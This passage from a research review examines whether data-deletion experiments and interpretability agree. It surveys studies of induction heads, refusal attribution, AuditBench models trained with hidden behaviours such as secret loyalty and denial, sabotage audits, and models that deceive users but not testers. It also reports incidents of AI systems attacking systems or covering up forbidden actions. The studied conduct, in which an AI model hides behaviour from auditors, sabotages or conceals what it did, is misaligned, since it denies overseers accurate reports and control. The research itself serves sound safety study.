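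In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested the link by adding data that should strengthen induction heads. They mixed snippets into ordinary pretraining text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero. They also trained models on snippets with the second half reversed and on a mixture of both kinds.

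The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but did not consistently improve in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or picking an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text was clearly the best.

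Among the largest models, the one trained on ordinary text performed better, but it also had earlier and stronger induction heads. This is what one would expect if the heads help, so the result is weaker evidence against the link than it first appears. The results for the smaller models are stronger evidence against it, but the snippets replaced some natural text and made models of every size worse at predicting ordinary text. That loss could have canceled out a benefit from stronger heads.

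Sabry and Belz then switched off the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in average score on the simpler tasks for models trained on ordinary text and for models trained on text with repeated snippets.

| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads off | Ordinary text, random heads off | Snippets, induction heads off | Snippets, random heads off |
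|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Switching off induction heads hurt the models trained on ordinary text more than those trained with snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that the models trained on ordinary text relied on a few important heads, while the snippets created redundant ones. This is plausible, but the measurements are noisy, since switching off random heads improved one model by 17%. The conclusion also depends on how the results are compared with those for random heads. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between switching off induction heads and switching off random heads is 10.4 points for ordinary text and 14.1 points with snippets, so by this measure the model trained with snippets was hurt more.

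The study still suggests that changing the data can strengthen a component without improving the behavior it is supposed to produce, so researchers need to measure both. Similarly, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became much more active even when there was too little bad data to cause misaligned answers.

### Refusal without a known circuit

Researchers don't know which circuits produce most dangerous behaviors, so they can't apply Chen and colleagues' method to them directly. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the circuit with a simple equation that predicts refusal from SAE features:

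predicted refusal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅

Each x is the activity of one feature in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and each w is that feature's weight in the equation. The researchers chose 75 features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted the weights to the log-probability that the model would answer "I can't".

They then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they made a single training step and calculated how the weights would change. An example can change the weights by altering how active the features are on the test prompts, or by altering how likely the model is to refuse them. The overall influence of an example is:

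influence = (change in w₁ × w₁) + … + (change in w₇₅ × w₇₅)

A positive value means that the example strengthens the pattern already in the equation. The separate terms show which features the example affects. Many examples also affected unintended features, and for some this was the main effect. Retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

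However, the equation is only a rough description of the model. On a mixture of new harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. The margin was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where the equation scored 63.9% and guessing would have scored 50%. One feature responded both to requests for conspiracy theories and to a harmless task involving email subject lines, but the equation has only one weight for it.

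The retraining result suggests that the method can pick out unhelpful examples, so it is evidence that deletion and mechanistic interpretability agree on the data. It is not evidence that they agree on the component, because the equation summarizes the model's behavior and is not a part of the model that a deletion could remove.

### Looking for the same explanation

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover something that other researchers have hidden in a model. In one that Anthropic ran in March 2025, teams looked for a hidden objective. The organizers of such a game know the right answer, so researchers could use one to test whether the training data and the model's internals lead to the same explanation.

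Anthropic later built AI agents for this kind of work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that uses chat, data analysis and other tools. In tests, the agents uncovered hidden goals. But when an agent can combine several tools, its success doesn't show how much each one contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools one at a time. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behavior, which gave 56 models.

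The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
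| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the investigator starts and the model continues | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used another language model to write varied prompts, and none required access to the tested model's internals. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Some other internal methods helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

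The SAEs may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool enough, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might do better with the same SAE features.

None of the 13 setups let the investigator search the training data, so *AuditBench* compares internal tools with conversation rather than with data. But the plain-text tool may have searched the data indirectly. It succeeded most often, up to 86.6% of the time, on models trained on documents about their own behavior. Such a model might reproduce parts of those documents when it continues plain text. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the fine-tuning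 data of some models trained this way. In such cases, the internal evidence and the data could lead to the same explanation because the internal evidence reveals what is in the data.

A fairer test would give one group of investigators the training data and another access to the model's internals, and have each group write down its explanation before seeing the other's. The explanations would also have to make comparable predictions, because "the model learned flattery from these conversations" and "this feature increases praise" could both be true without confirming each other. For example, if one group concluded from the data that the model flattered only people who shared their writing, a feature that caused flattery should be active mainly in those conversations. Researchers could then delete the suspected examples, retrain the model, and check both the behavior and the feature.

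### When a model hides its behavior

Deception makes it harder to compare the approaches, because a deletion experiment needs an outcome that researchers can measure. Suppose a model deceives 30% of its users but only 1% of testers, because it usually recognizes a test. If it had been trained without certain documents, it would deceive 5% of users and still 1% of testers. Deleting those documents would prevent most of the deception, but researchers would see no effect in their tests.

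Deleting data that taught a model to conceal a behavior could make the model seem worse, when the behavior has only become easier to see. The *AuditBench* models often admitted their hidden behavior before the researchers trained them not to. If someone used these admissions to measure the behavior, removing that second stage of training would appear to increase it.

Sheshadri and colleagues could avoid this problem because they knew which behaviors they had hidden. They wrote scenarios to bring out each behavior and confirmed that the models still showed it after being trained not to confess. Researchers who investigate a natural behavior may not know which scenario to try. The models in *AuditBench* were also easier to study than a fully deceptive model would be, because they had learned to deny their behavior but not to stop it when someone might be watching.

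*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. This is good evidence that the audit would catch open sabotage, but it does not show how well it would work on a model that hides its intentions.

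Internal methods don't depend entirely on what a model writes, so researchers could use an internal measure, such as how strongly a probe for deception responds, as the outcome of a deletion experiment. If the response fell after deleting the chosen data but not after deleting random data, the chosen data would be a plausible source of the response, even if the model behaved well in every test.

However, an internal measure can also be misleading. A probe may respond to text about deception rather than to an intention to deceive. Deleting data could then weaken the probe's response without making the model more honest, just as stronger induction heads did not always improve in-context learning. Retraining could also change how the model represents deception, so that a probe trained on the original model no longer works. Researchers could check for these problems by training models to deceive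 in ways that are easy to observe, then deleting the responsible data and seeing whether the probe's response and the deceptive behavior both decrease. They would still have to assume that the probe works equally well on deception they can't observe.

### A change in priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes model cognition at other levels of detail.

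One reason for the change is that newer models can reason more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey is concerned that people will therefore catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which makes tools that inspect its internal activity more urgent.

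Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision, which internal methods are well suited to finding out. A deletion experiment would instead address why training produced a model that would make that decision.

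Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward solving practical problems. Tests of whether deletion and interpretability agree on the component may therefore remain rare for complex behaviors. Chen and colleagues could check whether a deletion affected induction heads because earlier researchers had worked out what those heads do. Researchers have no comparable account of deception in a frontier model.

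### Which cases test which kind of agreement

The table includes experiments that added or replaced data where they bear on the same question.

| Case | Kind of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri: harmful compliance in OLMo 2 | Data | Yes, for most of the fault |
| Blank and colleagues: sycophancy in OLMo 3 | Data | No |
| Rosser and Lee: planted financial advice | Data | Yes, but a model reading the text did better than a probe |
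| Rosser and Lee: assistant habits in OLMo 3 | Data | Clearly only for refusal |
| Kowal and colleagues: emergent misalignment | Data | Mostly yes |
| Habibi and colleagues: refusal | Data | Yes, with gains of up to 4.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues: induction heads | Component | Yes for when the heads formed, no for their final strength |
| *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* | Component | No small subset of examples was critical |
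| Wang and colleagues: the toxic persona feature | Component | Partly, since the feature changed before the behavior did |
| Sabry and Belz: added copying snippets | Component | Stronger heads did not reliably improve the behavior |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: hidden behaviors | Explanation | Not tested, because investigators could not search the data |

Few studies directly test whether the two methods agree on anything beyond which data matter. Only Chen and colleagues deleted pretraining data from a language model and measured both a well-understood component and the ability it is thought to support. Their largest retrained model had 160 million parameters, and the behavior they studied was learning from context, not deception. None of these cases had separate investigators explain the same behavior from the data and from the model's internals, then test their explanations with a deletion.

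## What deletion experiments cost and how far they scale

Chen and colleagues ranked texts for induction heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the largest model they retrained had 160 million parameters, mainly because of the cost. Researchers can rank a whole dataset with one trained model, but to test the ranking they have to train a new model for every deletion, or several if they repeat each run with different seeds.

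### The price of sixty training runs

To predict a token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. This gives a standard estimate of training compute, which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use to compare pretraining runs:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

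Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, which is close to the scale of OLMo 3 7B, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If researchers split the data into 20 groups, delete one group at a time, and train with three seeds for each deletion, they need 60 runs, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, plus three runs on the full data for comparison.

The table shows what such runs cost at $2.50 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip. Goodfire used the same price in its OLMo 2 study. The costs assume that the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

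| Training run | Operations | One run | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 | $63,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (mid-training only) | 4.2 × 10²¹ | $7,300 | $440,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | $40,000 | $2.4 million |
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | $440,000 | $26 million |
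| A frontier model | 10²⁶ | $170 million | $10 billion |

The third row matches the models in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*. At that price, deleting each of the 410 million pretraining documents one at a time would cost about $16 trillion with one seed, and most of the effects would be too small to detect.

The figure for frontier models comes from Anthropic, which said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes post-training. One reader replied that the largest Claude models may have used more. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

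Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Repeating a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations 60 times would cost about the same. But 60 runs of the 7-billion-parameter model would take only 15% of the operations in a single frontier run.

### Measured costs of ranking and retraining

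In the OLMo 2 study, Goodfire's researchers ranked 378,000 preference pairs in three ways. Their probe took about 12 GPU-hours ($30) and the gradient method took 128 ($320). The language model that judged toxicity cost $500 in fees.

The $30 does not include building the probe. To find clear examples of the fault, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from two models, with and without formatting instructions, and had GPT-5-mini score them. The total was 3.2 million answers, about four times the number of responses in the preference data. If each score cost as much as in the judge's ranking, the search cost about $2,000. A smaller search might have been enough, but the judge could be the cheapest option for a single fault that someone can already describe.

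Repeating DPO also takes fairly little compute. If the two responses in a pair total 1,000 tokens, one run on all the pairs takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, including those of the frozen model that DPO uses for comparison. That is about 15 GPU-hours, or less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for pretraining on 6 trillion tokens. Researchers can therefore test several rankings and deletion sizes.

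In the OLMo 3 study of assistant habits, Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC calculation took about two hours on eight H200 chips. Most of that time was spent fitting the curvature matrix, which they could reuse for every habit. The judge had to read the data again for each habit and cost more than EK-FAC. Retraining still took most of the time and money. Testing seven habits with four rankings and two deletion sizes requires 56 models, even with one seed each. One series of successive deletions took more than two hours, so they ran it for only one habit and one ranking.

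The compute needed to rank texts can grow more slowly than the model. Chen and colleagues needed 11.6 GPU-hours to rank texts for one head in a 14-million-parameter model and 384 GPU-hours in a 7-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. The second model was 500 times larger, but the ranking took only 33 times as many GPU-hours, partly because the method covers just one head's parameters.

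### Training on less

Rosser and Lee reduced the compute needed for retraining by fitting a LoRA adapter to 1% of the SFT data. Nearly all of the reduction came from using less data. The adapter itself avoids at most about a third of the operations, because every token still has to pass forward and backward through the whole model.

A small sample can miss the cause of a habit that comes from only a few examples. If 300 of the 2.27 million SFT examples produced a habit, a 1% sample would contain about three of them, which might be too few to teach it. Rosser and Lee also left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens, so their experiment could not trace a habit that comes mainly from long reasoning. A random sample works better when the cause is spread across many examples, but using a LoRA adapter may still change the result. In experiments on subliminal learning, full fine-tuning needed much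 more data than LoRA to pass on a trait.

The test with planted financial advice shows that deletion can work with an adapter when the cause is large and obvious. It does not show that full SFT would produce the same results as an adapter for the assistant habits. Researchers could check this by repeating two of the deletions with full SFT, one that worked (refusal) and one that failed.

Another way to save compute is to delete data only during a short window of training. Chen and colleagues could choose the right window because they had a score for each induction head and could see when the score rose. Public checkpoints were too far apart for this, so they retrained the Pythia models and saved checkpoints more often. In the 160-million-parameter model, the window ended before step 800, while developers often save a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps.

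We don't know of such a window for a behavior like blackmail, and the choice of window can change the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about badly behaved AI harmed the base model much more when the researchers added them only in mid-training than when they added them throughout training.

Restarting from a late checkpoint involves no approximation if the deleted data had not yet appeared in training. Goodfire's researchers could restart from the SFT checkpoint because the earlier stages had not used the DPO pairs. Researchers could also delete documents from OLMo 3 7B's mid-training data and retrain for about $7,300 a run, plus the cost of repeating the later stages. But if those documents were stories that also appeared in pretraining, the restarted model would already have learned from them. Deleting stories from only the last tenth of pretraining would leave most of them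 in the data, so the model's behavior might not change if the stories' effects are redundant.

### Merging models trained on separate data

Researchers could also train a copy of a model on each group of data and average the copies' parameters. They would imitate deleting a group by leaving its copy out of the average. With 20 groups, 20 training runs would be enough to build over a million combinations, each with almost no extra computation.

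However, averaging does not generally give the same model as training on all the data together. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. The loss on group A is 3θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on group B is (θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4. Averaging the copy trained on A with the copy trained on B gives θ = 2, but joint training gives θ = 1 because A's loss rises more steeply. Deleting B from the joint training data therefore moves θ from 1 to 0, a change of 1, while the estimate from averaging is a change of 2.

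Giving A's copy three times the weight would fix this example. In a large model, though, the steepness varies between parameters and changes as the copies move apart. Averaging also misses anything a model would learn only from training on two groups together, and so do FlexOlmo's separately trained modules. Merging could still help researchers choose a few combinations to retrain, as long as they check some of its predictions first.

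### Small models as proxies

The most common shortcut is to run the experiment on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data have similar effects on small and large models. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets and measured the loss on six test sets.

A model with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute than the largest one, but the training sets that gave it a lower loss generally gave the largest model a lower loss too. A model with 40 million parameters took 370 times less compute, but its results matched the largest model's poorly on two of the six test sets, both of which involve answering factual questions.

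Small models could be informative even when they couldn't do the task. On two tests, they chose the right answer no more often than chance, but their losses still tracked those of the largest model. The probability a small model gives to a deceptive answer might therefore show which data encourages deception, even if the model never deceives anyone.

Ranking individual examples is harder. Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether a small model's attribution scores could predict the results of retraining a large one. With a proxy 1,000 times smaller than the large model, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. But even 0.21 is low, so neither model's attributions predicted the results well. When the researchers used proxies to select pretraining text, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute dropped to a quarter of the large model's. All the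 proxies still beat random selection.

In a larger test at the Allen Institute for AI, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. Some of the corpora were made by deleting part of another corpus, such as its code or its Reddit data. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller model used about 2% of the larger model's compute.

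Fitting a trend through several model sizes worked no better than comparing the corpora at one size. Stopping a larger model early worked as well as fully training a smaller one with the same compute. Small models predicted the result much better on some tests than on others. Results on one set of reading questions were hardly predictable except from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. On several other tests, scoring models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, instead of by how many answers they got right, made over 80% of comparisons predictable with 0.01% of the compute.

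These results support using proxies to compare corpora, but they don't directly cover dangerous behavior. Both studies measured general language ability and knowledge in models with at most 1 billion parameters. The corpora before and after a deletion are also usually very similar, which makes them harder to rank than two corpora built from different sources. A proxy trained with 1/175 of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation model would still need 5.7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as the 7-billion-parameter run.

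Findings about dispositions may carry over from small models to large ones less well than findings about knowledge. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's objection to being shut down. The top-ranked texts shared the response's theme in their largest model but only its wording in a small one. Someone who used the small model to choose what to delete from the large model's training data might have removed the wrong texts.

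A comparison of base models can also miss changes from post-training. Radar Digital reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

### Problems that remain with a larger budget

Some behaviors are hard to study in a small model even with a large budget. OLMo 3 7B almost never identifies the opportunity for blackmail, so a deletion could not lower its blackmail rate. Researchers could instead measure the probability it assigns to a blackmail email that another model wrote. But that probability also depends on the email's style, so a deletion could change it without changing the model's tendency to blackmail.

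Small effects are hard to detect with only a few runs because results vary between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, accuracy could have a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 percentage points, even for their largest models. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs on each side of a comparison, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a real effect of 2 points could easily be missed. Reducing that error to 0.5 points would take 32 runs on each side. Studying behaviors that come from reinforcement learning may take even more runs, since the habit Nautiyal planted appeared at very different rates in identical runs.

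Testing for interactions between groups of data takes many more runs. Twenty groups form 190 pairs, so deleting every pair with three seeds would take 570 runs, or about $250 million for the 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting every set of three groups would take another 3,420.

Researchers can learn more from each run by deleting a different half of the groups each time. In 60 balanced runs, each group is present 30 times and absent 30 times, so every run helps estimate the effect of every group. With the same variation between seeds, the typical error falls to about 0.5 points. Some runs would lack both forum posts and novels, which could reveal that each makes up for the loss of the other. But this design measures a group's average effect when half of the groups are missing, which may differ from the effect of deleting it from the full corpus.

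Outside researchers also lack the data for most leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that companies rarely share even their pretraining loss, which is far less sensitive than the training data. Outsiders can sometimes add data by fine-tuning closed models, as they have with GPT-4o, but they cannot delete data a company has already used. Downloading a model's parameters doesn't give them its training data either. Vetter and colleagues had the parameters of four models but had to search a different developer's corpus. An exact deletion also requires the training code, the order of the data, a checkpoint from before the deleted data appeared and, for reinforcement learning, the graders.

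### Who can run which experiments

A university group can afford many small pretraining runs. Khaddaj and colleagues describe 760 million parameters as the largest size their academic budget allowed. Sixty runs, each training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, would take about 130 days on a single machine with eight H100s. A university group can also afford to test deletions from preference data on 7-billion-parameter models, if the developer has released the data and the checkpoint from before DPO.

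For about $480,000, a well-funded institute could pretrain 12 models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, using three random seeds for each of four corpora: the full data, the data without the suspected documents, the data without random documents, and the data without harmless documents on the same subject. This would address the main gaps in the pretraining studies, which had one run per condition and no random-deletion control. Repeating the experiment with 6 trillion tokens would cost about $5 million.

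Frontier companies can afford 60 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, and they have the data to test their own corpora. They may already be running similar experiments for other reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that these companies spend a lot of compute comparing training recipes before they commit to a large run. When they compare corpora with and without a source, they could also test the resulting models for deception at little extra cost.

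A company could perhaps justify repeating a frontier run once to study a very serious behavior, but hardly often enough to rule out differences between seeds. Time is also an obstacle, because companies have been training for longer as well as on more chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If one run took three months, 60 in a row would take 15 years, and running them all at once would take 60 times as many chips.

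Outsiders could still help choose the experiments. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has proposed giving independent evaluators access to AI companies' internal processes. If that access included training data and early checkpoints, evaluators could specify a deletion and its controls, and the company could retrain the model.
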